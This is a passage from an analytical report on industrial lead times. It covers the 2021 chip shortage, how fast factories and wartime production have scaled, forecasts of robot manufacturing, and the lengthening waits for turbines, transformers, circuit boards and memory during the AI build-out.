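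Chip companies' orders varied more than demand even before the shortage. Across 238 semiconductor companies between 2010 and 2020, the variance of orders averaged 2.77 times that of demand. The same ratio for working capital, the cash that a firm has tied up in stock and unpaid bills, was 3.95. The swings were larger in small firms and in those that waited longer for supplies or payment. These are correlations, so long waits may not be the cause, and the data end before the shortage took hold. Still, they suggest that the bullwhip effect also makes it harder for suppliers to pay for new capacity, because their cash swings so much.

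Simulations are more reliable about the direction of the bullwhip effect than about its size. *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) modelled a four-tier chip supply chain in which the variance of orders grew 427-fold from one end to the other. But under one ordering rule, the amplification measured with artificial demand differed from the amplification measured with real chip sales by a factor of 155.

### What better planning could have changed

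If carmakers had kept their orders in 2020, the shortage would mostly have moved to other products, such as laptops. Chip factories were running at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of that year, so other buyers soon used the capacity that carmakers gave up.

Moving the shortage to other products would still have been valuable, since the chips for all the missing cars came to less than 1% of world chip sales. A planner that could see every order and every use would have given those chips to car plants and accepted small losses elsewhere. Not all capacity would have been suitable, because a microcontroller designed for a 90-nanometre line can't simply move to a 5-nanometre one. But phones and appliances also use older chips, such as power-management chips, and some of the lines that make them might have been able to make car chips instead.

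Liu had TSMC staff compare several data sources to work out which customers needed chips and which were stockpiling. TSMC then delayed orders from valued clients whose need seemed less urgent, which Liu said the company had never had to do before. An AI system with the same data could probably make these comparisons faster and for more customers, but someone would still need the authority to delay a large client's orders.

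Stockpiling wasted capacity that was already short. The 25 extra days of stock in the Polish accounts are worth about 7% of a year's sales. If buyers everywhere had built up stock on that scale within a year, it would account for roughly two fifths of the 17% rise in demand. That is a very rough guess, because part of the 7% reflects higher prices, the firms also bought materials other than chips, and 12 companies can't represent the world.

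Carmakers could also have protected themselves by stockpiling chips, which would not have required a better forecast. A six-month stock costs $225 for each car built per year. If money and storage cost 10% a year, holding that stock adds about $23 to the cost of a car that sells for $27,000. Chips are best used within two years because their metal contacts oxidise, so carmakers would need to use and replace the stock regularly, and a new model might make some of it useless. They would also need to build the stock before a shortage, since trying to build it in 2021 would have made the queue longer for everyone.

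#### Factories that did not exist

Allocation could not make up for missing capacity, which took years to build. Urbańczyk estimates that building and starting a chip factory takes two to three years, so decisions to build made in 2021 would raise supply only from about 2024. Some earlier projects were due to start production in the second half of 2022.

Chipmakers could have foreseen some of the demand. According to the Commerce Department, electric cars and 5G phone networks were already raising demand before 2020, and equipment for making older chips was already hard to get. But *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) notes that demand for older chips has historically risen and fallen, and that many manufacturers expected demand to have faded by the time a new factory opened.

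The maker of an older chip also earns very little from the car that depends on it. Carmakers lost $210 billion of revenue in a year, and by Urbańczyk's figures a large chip factory costs roughly $10 billion to $17 billion. The carmakers could have paid for a factory, left it idle in normal years, and still come out ahead if it had prevented much of that loss. They had no such arrangement in 2020. Ford and GM announced partnerships with chip manufacturers in late 2021, which at least shortened the chain of customers that Liu complained about.

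#### Fires, storms and lockdowns

The Commerce Department lists factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 shutdowns among the disruptions. TIME adds a severe drought in Taiwan, where chip factories need a lot of water. No planner could have prevented these events, but the damage they do depends on how many chips manufacturers keep in stock. The department warned that a chip plant abroad might close for two or three weeks while its American customer had three to five days of chips.

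In the port-closure game that Joo and colleagues used to test language models, a three-day stoppage raised costs by 19.4% for a lean supply chain and by only 2.5% for an overstocked one. The overstocked chain was still almost twice as expensive. Extra stock is a poor bargain when every product costs about the same to store, but a much better one for a part that makes up a tiny share of a product's value and can delay the whole product when it runs short.

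### The glut, and suppliers who doubted their customers

The shortage eased before most of the new factories were ready. Susquehanna analyst Christopher Rolland attributed the fall in lead times in late 2022 mainly to weaker demand and only secondarily to more supply, according to fDi Intelligence. Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022) reports that demand for phones and personal computers had slowed by August, although chipmakers still could not fill all the orders for some other types of chips. Chip companies began to cut costs and review their investment plans. By 2023, a glut had lowered memory chip prices by more than 10%, according to Arief.

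SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reports that distributors were reluctant to shorten the lead times they quoted because they feared customers would then cancel orders. Quoted lead times may therefore have stayed high after actual lead times had fallen, which would have encouraged the over-ordering that caused part of the problem. An AI planner that learned from quoted lead times would then overestimate the actual ones.

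Chipmakers expanded despite doubts that all their orders reflected real demand. Their capital spending had never passed $115 billion a year before 2021. The industry association expected them to spend almost $150 billion that year and more in 2022. If chipmakers had taken every order at face value, they would have spent even more, and much of the extra capacity would have opened after demand had dropped. A factory begun at the start of 2021 and finished in two and a half years would have opened in mid-2023, more than a year after lead times peaked.

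So suppliers who discount orders in a shortage can be right, as Boeing's suppliers were in 1998. Chip suppliers also had past downturns as a reason for caution. SNV's *Understanding the global chip shortages* (2021), a policy brief from a German think tank, notes that the chip industry's periods of double-digit growth have repeatedly turned into stagnation or decline, partly because most chips go into consumer electronics.

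But the 2023 glut doesn't prove that any microcontroller maker that refused to expand in 2021 was right. Prices fell for memory, while the worst shortages were in older microcontrollers and analogue chips, which come from different factories. And memory makers that concluded from the glut that they should build less would have been badly placed for the shortage that AI demand caused in 2025 and 2026.

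The shortage suggests that better planning could slow some parts of an AI-driven boom and speed up others. With better information, chipmakers could have learned that many orders were false, and would then have built less. They could also have learned which orders were real, and might then have built older-process capacity sooner.

### What a proper estimate would need

Nobody has measured how much of the shortage better planning could have prevented, and the causes overlap too much to simply add up their effects. Suppose a fire closes a chip plant for 21 days and its customer, with five days of stock, stops production for 16. Either 40 days of stock or no fire would have prevented the whole stoppage, so adding the two effects would count the 16 days twice. A sound estimate would have to simulate the whole period several times, changing one cause at a time and then several together, and report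 a range.

Those reruns would need records that no single firm has:

- Every order from 2019 to 2023, with its later changes and cancellations, and a way to recognise the same need in orders to two suppliers.
- Stocks at each tier by type of chip, since totals mix the missing part with the 199 others.
- Output and capacity by process, including which lines could have switched from one product to another.
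- The dates and lost output of each fire, storm and lockdown.

Some of this data has existed for single companies. For example, Terwiesch and colleagues followed thousands of one chipmaker's forecast orders to see which became purchases. Collecting such data across an industry is harder because buyers don't want competitors or suppliers to know their true needs.

Ulrich, Mester and colleagues (2025), from Infineon and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, propose a way around that in *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains*. Firms at every tier would answer a short monthly survey about the demand they have received, the demand they expect over the next two years, their stocks and the cancellations they see. Software would encrypt each answer and split it into pieces before it left the company, so that computers could calculate an average without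 anyone seeing a single firm's figures. Each average would need at least five participants, because with only two, each could work out the other's answer. The survey would be separate from the ordering system, so a firm that admitted to needing less would not risk getting fewer chips.

The proposal so far has only example data. Its averages weight small and large firms equally, and firms report percentage changes instead of numbers of chips. The results could therefore show that orders were exceeding real demand, but not by how many chips. Anonymity also makes it harder to catch a firm that lies. Even so, a survey like this in 2021 could have shown whether cancellations were rising while chipmakers were deciding how much to build.

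## How fast factories and production have grown under urgent demand

Chipmakers that decided in 2021 to build new factories could not expect chips from them until about 2024. But Tesla delivered the first cars from a new plant in Shanghai less than a year after construction began, and American output of fighter planes nearly tripled every year during the Second World War. These cases are some of the best evidence of how short the physical part of a lead time can be, though both had government help that most factory owners don't get.

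### A car factory in under a year

Binder's series cites the Shanghai plant, "built in 168 days", as evidence that good builders already need only about six months. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports 168 working days from permits to connecting the electricity, and attributes the figure to China's state news agency. That is nearly eight months at five working days a week, and about six only if crews worked six or seven days a week.

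A connected building may still be months from production. At Tesla's Shanghai factory, the first phase of construction took seven months, and the assembly lines still had to be built, according to Liao's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase* (2019). Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the factory was ready for production 10 months after breaking ground. The first buyers, who were Tesla employees, got their cars 357 days after construction began, according to DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019).

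Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, put the time to trial production at one of Tesla's Shanghai plants at eight months. They think a new Chinese factory would take 6 to 9 months when demand is huge and money is not a constraint, compared with a more usual 10 to 12. Tesla's other Shanghai plant took nine months from the start of construction to its first product, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. The six-month figure looks more like a guess at how quickly a factory could be built with enough money.

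In most Western countries, equivalent projects take two years or more. Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) reports that Tesla's Nevada plant took twice as long to start making batteries as its plant in China, where the company won quick approvals and cheap loans. Some of the difference therefore comes from government support rather than faster construction. An analyst told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how quickly regulators acted.

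In the West, the fastest way to set up a factory is to convert an existing plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full refit of an American car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, and Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric vehicles. Chinese firms save little time by converting plants, because they can build new ones almost as quickly.

### Chip factories take twice as long everywhere

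Car assembly is one of the easier kinds of manufacturing, and chip factories take longer to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting permits and other preparation beforehand. Japan was the fastest region at 584 days, and the Americas averaged 736. The 95 that China built in the 2010s took an average of 675 days, or almost two years, although China can build a car plant in one.

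American builders took 665 days to build a chip factory in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, a slowdown that physical limits don't explain. A very large factory took about 20 months in Taiwan, compared with 38 in the United States including permits and design, according to an executive at the construction firm Exyte quoted in Semiconductor Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and American crews not building around the clock. The executive put more weight on experience, saying Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain because the crews do this work every day.

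TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about five years to build, and the company plans to build later ones there in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. An AI system that had learned from the records of hundreds of such projects might save a newcomer some of those three extra years. It would probably save much less time in Taiwan, where builders already have the experience and the suppliers.

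A large chip factory also takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build, according to Exyte. Over 20 months, that means an average of nearly 9,000 people on site, if each works 200 hours a month. Crews then have to connect about 2,000 machines, each with some 50 pipes, cables and other links. Robots could add labour and work at night, but past some point they would get in one another's way. When TSMC needs capacity quickly, it builds several plants at once. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC aims to start mass production of its 2-nanometre chips at five facilities within the first year, an unprecedented number.

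### How fast output has grown after a shock

Denain and Rivière looked for cases where a sudden need forced up output of a complicated product. For each, they compared yearly growth before and after the shock. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 8 months |
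| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small video-piloted drones, world, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that a shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases, which exclude the highest and lowest rows. Leaving out rubber is sensible because the industry started from almost nothing, so its first factories multiplied output many times over. Even with unlimited government money, it took four years to build. The drone row is harder to interpret. Its 32% growth seems too low for Ukraine, where the war took production from artisan workshops to more than two million drones a year,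 so the figure may describe a wider market.

Six cases is a small sample, and people remember these because the production drives succeeded. But they show that output of one complicated product can double yearly. Three of the six grew much faster than that, and Soviet tanks came close.

### How full factories made more planes

Idle workers going back to work cannot fully explain the wartime growth. According to Ilzetzki (2023) in *Learning by Necessity*, the American economy was near full employment by the end of 1941. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and two leading economists estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. The United States built about twice that many in 1944 alone.

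Ilzetzki used monthly wartime records from individual production lines to find out how orders affected productivity. The military gave more orders to the plants it expected to deliver, so simply comparing plants would be misleading. Ilzetzki instead measured demand using the national output of each broad type of aircraft at all the other plants, because the country's need for bombers or fighters depended on the war rather than on how well one factory was doing.

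Each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's output per unit of labour and capital by about a third of 1%. If that ratio held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would become 26% more productive and need only 59% more workers and machines. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants already running close to full capacity.

Managers replaced nearly handmade production with production lines and worked to reduce absenteeism. The busiest plants also outsourced 10% of their production hours within six months of a rise in demand, which helped them but shifted some of the load to their suppliers.

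This suggests that a full plant can often make more without a new building, which matters for industries with long order books. How much more depends on how the plant works today. Before the war, most aircraft were made to each buyer's specification. To speed up production, the military agreed to buy standard models and modified them at its own centres. Transformer makers, who build about 1.3 units per design, resemble those aircraft makers, and AI engineers might help them make the same change. Modern chip factories have already made it and probably have less left to gain.

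### How many robots by 2030

Denain and Rivière apply this history to robots. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, so that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Denain and Rivière assume output will reach about 200,000 a year by the time demand jumps. Three years of growth at the accelerated rates would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

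They then check this against what a factory needs, using RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory that makes a few hundred robots a year and aims for 10,000. If RoboFab reaches 60% of its target, making 10 million robots a year at that rate would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

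The staffing estimate may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and about 1,600 factories like it would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to use fewer people per robot, as car plants do, but the improvement would have to be large to bring staffing down to the estimate. A country with a large manufacturing workforce could still hire 800,000 people, but training them while the factories are being built, as the study suggests, would be harder.

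Parts are a tighter limit. The scarcest are precision *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the simple humanoid in the study uses six, so existing output would supply 500,000 robots even if no other buyer got any. The table gives the same calculation for other parts and shows how much production would have to grow to supply 10 million robots.

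| Part | Humanoids a year from today's world output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20× |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20× |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10× |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8× |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million | 8× |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7× |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7× |
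| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2× |

If reducer output rose tenfold, sensors and encoders would become the bottleneck unless their makers also expanded fourfold. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and robots like that could triple the number of reducers needed, though warehouses and light factories may not need such hands.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips. They need accuracy to micrometres, not nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on existing plans and think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a shock. Over three years, that would be 2.2 to 3.1 times a year, about as fast as wartime fighter planes. Combining the limits gives these estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030:

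| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs nearly everything to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The lowest humanoid range implies growth of 2.0 to 2.5 times a year, no faster than the growth the study assumes before the shock. This range includes no speedup from the emergency because new factories and reducer lines take most of the first year to open.

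The study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run everything. It also leaves out robots building robots, which its authors expect to shorten the schedule after the first few waves of production. It is therefore useful for estimating the starting conditions of Binder's economy, but not its later growth.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that converted car factories could make roughly a billion robots a year, and could perhaps reach that rate in under five years. He starts from the 135 billion kilograms of cars that the world makes each year and assumes that the factories would be half as efficient at making 80-kilogram robots. He also guesses that with help from superintelligent AI, the expansion would be 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

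The weight of cars a plant makes is a poor guide to how many robots it could make, because a car has far fewer precision joints than a robot. A billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times today's output. Even if factories were making 15 million robots a year at the end of 2030, output would have to grow eightfold each year to reach a billion a year two years later, faster than in any of the wartime cases. Todd asks readers for other parts that could become bottlenecks, and reducers look like one.

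### Steps that money cannot hurry

Some processes have a physical minimum time, but many of these minimums are shorter than current production times suggest. For example, TSMC's 5-nanometre wafers take about three months to go through the factory, and its 3-nanometre wafers take longer, according to SemiAnalysis. The wafers probably spend most of that time waiting.

*Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a detailed simulation of a chip factory with breakdowns, rush orders and more than 1,000 machines. Wafers travel in groups called lots, and each lot goes through at least 500 steps. The researchers trained a neural network to choose which waiting lot to process next. The table compares the average time a lot takes with the theoretical minimum, in days.

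| Type of lot | Minimum | Standard rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, factory with 2 products | 17.3 | 70.8 | 52.2 |
| Regular, factory with 10 products | 17.3 | 52.3 | 44.2 |
| Priority ("hot"), factory with 2 products | 19.7 | 26.9 | 26.5 |

Under the standard rule, regular lots in the two-product factory spend three quarters of their time waiting. The network removed about a third of that wait using the same machines, without slowing priority lots. This is good evidence that AI planning can shorten queues inside a factory, though staff would have to trust a system whose choices sometimes look wrong.

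The priority lots get within about a week of their minimum time, but not all wafers can. FabTime (2018), whose software tracks the flow of wafers, explains that a priority lot jumps the queue and makes the lots behind it wait longer. If priority lots use a share *h* of a machine's total time, the wait for regular lots grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). At 85% utilisation, giving 10% of lots priority lengthens the regular wait by about 9%, and giving 25% priority lengthens it by 27%. FabTime recommends keeping priority lots to 5% to 10% of the wafers in progress, and having no more than one or two lots that staff carry from machine to machine, with the next machine held empty for them.

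A different factory design could speed up production more. The Japanese start-up Rapidus says it will make 2-nanometre wafers in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and urgent ones in 15 (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). It processes wafers one at a time, so none has to wait for a batch to fill. These times are unproven in mass production, which Rapidus plans to begin in 2027.

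Making each wafer faster helps while engineers are still learning to make a new chip. Trial production usually starts about a year before mass production. Engineers who wait for each test batch before starting the next can fit four rounds into that year if a wafer takes 90 days, seven if it takes 50, and 24 if it takes 15. In mass production, faster processing doesn't necessarily increase output. By Little's law, a factory that takes 50 days to make each wafer instead of 120, but delivers the same number each month, has fewer wafers in progress.

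#### Concrete, linings and start-up

Concrete takes a month to reach full strength, but it can carry the next stage of work much sooner, and warmth or chemical additives speed up hardening. Builders can also have beams and columns cast elsewhere in advance, so that these parts don't have to cure on site.

Steel, glass and cement plants need furnaces lined with heat-resistant material. A freshly cast lining contains water, which turns to steam and cracks the lining if operators heat it too fast. They therefore raise the temperature gradually, over days for small furnaces and sometimes weeks for large ones. Lining the furnace with pieces that a supplier has already dried shortens this process, but operators still can't safely skip the slow heating.

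A month for concrete and two weeks for a furnace come to only 7% of the 682 days that an average chip factory takes to build. In a 90-day build, they would take up half the time, unless crews could do other work meanwhile. The more planners shorten the other steps, the more these delays determine the schedule.

Commissioning, when operators first start up a plant and bring it to steady production, is probably the hardest step to shorten. Chemical plants and refineries have to be cleaned, pressure-tested and heated in a set order, and a leak in one unit can hold up those downstream. The Exyte executive recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers run a detailed computer model of the plant and fix the problems they find before building it. AI is well suited to this work, but he gave no figures for the time saved, and his company sells such projects. A model also can't reveal a fault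 that nobody thought to include, such as a badly made weld.

### What a yearly doubling assumes about building

These records allow a rough test of the assumptions in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Assumption | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|
| Robot crews finish a factory building in 6 months | First phase of Tesla's Shanghai plant, 7 months |
| They finish it in 3 months | None among large factories |
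| Equipment arrives and starts work about 5 weeks after it is made | Standard machines, but not the tools of a chip factory |
| Output of a single product doubles every year | American fighters, tanks and synthetic rubber |
| All heavy industries double every year, together | None |

On the balanced path, the economy could grow quickly even at ordinary Western building speeds. If buildings took two years and equipment took three months to start working, the full model gives growth of 0.57 a year, which doubles the economy in about 15 months. With six-month buildings and the same equipment delay, doubling takes a little under 13 months. Building everything as slowly as chip factories would therefore add only about two months to each doubling, compared with six-month buildings.

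Construction speed matters much more during the transition. If building projects took two years instead of one, Binder's estimate of the time needed to first double electricity output would rise by about a year and a half. Much of the possible gain therefore comes from permits, local experience and night shifts, and AI can help with each of these only if governments and workers allow it.

The more serious gap is the lack of a precedent for all industries doubling together. American aircraft purchases peaked at about a tenth of pre-war GDP, and total government spending rose from 9% of GDP to 44%. War production grew so fast partly because it drew workers, metal and factories from the rest of the economy. Doubling every industry at once would instead depend on using machines to make more machines, on a scale that no wartime programme required.

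### What emergency programmes had

Wartime suppliers did not have to worry about demand. According to Ilzetzki, most American aircraft contracts repaid the maker's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. By the end of the war the law capped profits at 4%, and most makers' margins were lower than before or after the war. This suggests that removing the risk of idle capacity can do more to speed up production than promising high profits, which is encouraging for anyone trying to hurry transformer or reducer makers. That risk was real, since production fell sharply as soon as the war orders stopped.

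Suppliers of AI hardware may get similar guarantees from rich customers, who already pay deposits years ahead. Less wealthy buyers would need backing from a government or lender. AI planners could draft these contracts and audit the costs more cheaply than officials did in the 1940s, but customers, governments or lenders would still have to provide the money.

Emergency programmes also got priority over other work. A War Production Board coordinated American military purchases, and a special agency in Ohio managed the supply of airframes, engines and propellers. Tesla got a milder form of priority in Shanghai, where its cars were also exempt from a 10% purchase tax. Priority works by making others wait, both in a chip factory and across an economy. It can speed up the first wave of robot plants or power stations with little disruption elsewhere, as long as they are a small share of all construction,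 but it helps much less when half of all builders are working on urgent projects.

Finally, wartime governments had factories to convert. The American government could order car plants that had been busy before the war to make other products. The United States and Europe had no such programme for the shells they sent to Ukraine, and shell output grew 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for wartime fighters. Shells and planes are different products, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that legal powers and convertible plants matter a lot.

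Plants convert better when the old and new products have more in common. Two chips made with the same technology share about 90% of their production steps, but chips made with different technologies share only about half, according to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026). A car plant has the floor space, power supply and assembly workers to make robots, but not the machines to cut their reducer gears. Each plant can be converted only once, so after firms have converted every suitable one, further growth has to come from new factories, which take 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most of the West.

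## Whether the AI build-out has shortened its own lead times

The AI build-out is the closest thing industry now has to a wartime production drive. Its buyers have more money than almost any other equipment buyers, and they have the best AI systems. If money or AI could shorten industrial lead times quickly, lead times for the equipment they buy should have fallen first. Most have risen, though output of much of this equipment has also grown.

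### How long the waits have become

Gas turbines have the clearest record. GE Vernova, General Electric's former power division, reported that customers had ordered or reserved 55 gigawatts of turbines by the middle of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 116 gigawatts a year later (GE Vernova, 2026). The largest quarterly increase was 21 gigawatts, at the end of 2025. Managers expect the total to reach at least 130 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

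| Date | Ordered or reserved, gigawatts |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 |
| September 2025 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 116 |
| December 2026, expected | at least 130 |

GE Vernova planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 by 2028 and 30 by 2030. If output rises evenly between those dates, the company will finish its 116-gigawatt backlog in early 2031. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that it was already taking reservations for 2031 in July, which is consistent with this estimate. By the same arithmetic, the mid-2025 queue extended to early 2028, assuming the company shipped about 17 gigawatts in the following year. Over twelve months, a new customer's wait therefore grew from a little under three years to about four and a half.

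Transformer waits have been much steadier. Santiago Gallino, who teaches operations management at Wharton, puts the wait for a large unit at roughly two and a half years, about the same as Wood Mackenzie's averages for 2024 and 2025.

GE Vernova's grid-equipment segment makes transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that control and protect a power supply). *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the segment had an equipment order book of $42.2 billion and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing the order book by quarterly revenue, following Little's law, gives 10.8 quarters of work, or about 2.7 years. This is only a rough guide to the wait for switchgear, since the segment sells many products.

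Some electronics that used to arrive within weeks now take months. An analyst in Desmond's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* (2026) describes companies that were used to waiting 30 to 45 days for equipment and now wait six, 12 or even 18 months. A director at the chip designer Broadcom told Nikkei Asia in April that waits for printed circuit boards had gone from six weeks to six months, according to TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards*. The 30-month wait in many headlines comes from one unnamed board maker and applies to some of its orders. Another maker said an order placed in late October would arrive in late 2028, about two years later.

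| Equipment | Earlier wait | Wait in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, GE Vernova | under 3 years (mid-2025) | about 4.5 years |
| Large power transformers | 120 weeks (2024) | about 130 weeks |
| Grid equipment, GE Vernova | about 2.5 years (2025) | about 2.7 years |
| Servers, storage and network equipment | 30 to 45 days | 6 to 18 months |
| Circuit boards, Broadcom | 6 weeks | 6 months |

Some buyers can't order memory chips at all, so a lead time means little to them. Sherri Wang (2026) reports in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* that a Japanese distributor has stopped accepting new customers because it can't fully supply the ones it has. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027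 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028.

### From chips to glass

An AI server needs processors, memory, circuit boards and power. Its processors also need advanced packaging, in which a factory mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. While processors and packaging are the scarcest items, they limit how many servers anyone can build, and therefore the demand for everything else. When their output rises, manufacturers can build more servers, which need more memory and boards. *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (Flora Wang, June 2026) described shortages that had spread in this way from advanced chips and packaging to boards, memory and small components.

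The shortage then spread to other industries through memory chips. Data centres are on course to take 70% of high-end memory chips in 2026, and laptops, network switches and ordinary servers also need memory. Gartner, a research firm, told Desmond that memory prices had risen by 50% to 200% and some server prices by more than 125%.

Circuit boards consist of layers of glass fabric, resin and copper foil. A typical board has about 12 layers, but boards for AI servers are moving to 40 to 60, so each one uses several times as much material. The German board maker ILFA said in March that its wait for standard laminate, the sheet material factories use to make boards, had gone from a few days to about four weeks. A single Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90% of the special glass for the most advanced chip bases. The chairman of Unimicron, a large Taiwanese board maker, expects supplies of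 this glass, laminate and an insulating film for chip packages to fall about 20% short of demand in 2027, which would bring the shortage back to packaging.

Factories can't easily add board lines to catch up. Unimicron's chairman said that some key production machines now take 30 months to arrive, and that waits had lengthened for more than 80% of equipment and more than doubled for over a fifth of it. New lines also need the same scarce materials as the old ones, according to an alert from the Global Electronics Association, a trade body, described in Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026).

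Much of this was predictable in principle, because anyone with an AI server's design and a sales forecast could have worked out how much glass the industry would need. Glass and foil makers, several tiers upstream, probably had neither. A shared plan would have helped them start earlier, but perhaps not early enough. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku announced a copper foil plant in Malaysia in November 2026 and expects production to start in April 2031, almost four and a half years later. If it had committed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, production on the same schedule would have started in April 2027.

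That schedule is more than twice as long as the average time to build a chip factory, so physical limits probably don't explain all of it. A firm that was sure of its customers could presumably build faster.

### How much of the order book is real

Of the 62 gigawatts of turbines that GE Vernova had under contract in September 2025, 29 were firm orders and 33 were reservations of production slots, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). Gallino argues that latecomers will struggle to catch up with companies that reserved equipment early, even if they have plenty of money. That gives developers a good reason to reserve a turbine before they have a site or a customer.

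However, some of these buyers pay deposits, as Google has done, which makes a false order far more expensive to cancel than the duplicate microcontroller orders of 2021 were. Advance payments probably explain much of the difference between GE Vernova's free cash flow of $5.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and its net income of $0.6 billion.

Lead times for circuit boards are harder to judge. By the association's count, bookings rose 56.1% in the year to September 2026, while shipments rose 13.3%. If bookings and shipments were equal a year earlier, makers now receive orders for 138 boards for every 100 they ship.

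Some of what looks like over-ordering may be genuine, because buyers need to order more when waits lengthen. A buyer whose wait goes from six weeks to 26, as Broadcom's did, has to order an extra 20 weeks' supply, which is 38% of a year's use. We therefore can't tell from the figures how many orders exceed what buyers need, but they do suggest how sharply orders could drop. If waits fell back to six weeks within a year, the same buyers would order 38% less than they used, and makers' orders would fall from 138 to 62 while their customers went on using 100.

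The association expects some distortion. It advises manufacturers to avoid double-booking and wants any government support for new factories to allow for a fall in demand in 2027, when buyers might use up stock they bought early. Suppliers' warnings may also add to the rush. Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026), an interview with a board member of the supplier Confidee, reports that in July a large Chinese circuit-board maker told customers it couldn't deliver orders placed after 10 July before 2028. That gave every customer a reason to order as much as it could afford by the deadline, much as the language models did when Joo and colleagues warned them of a typhoon.

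Buyers suspect sellers of exaggerating too. Jason Chen of the computer maker Acer accused memory makers of hyping talk of a shortage lasting until 2030 to protect their profit margins. One leading laminate supplier has orders stretching through 2030, but those orders can change long before then.

Distributors have begun selling some of the personal computers they bought early in the year, before prices rose. The research firm IDC says this partly explains why worldwide shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026, to 62.7 million. Yet an executive at an American PC maker said the company was still struggling to get enough circuit boards, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers*. Falling demand for PCs hasn't freed many boards because manufacturers prefer to make the more profitable ones for AI servers.

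#### The fall in chip shares

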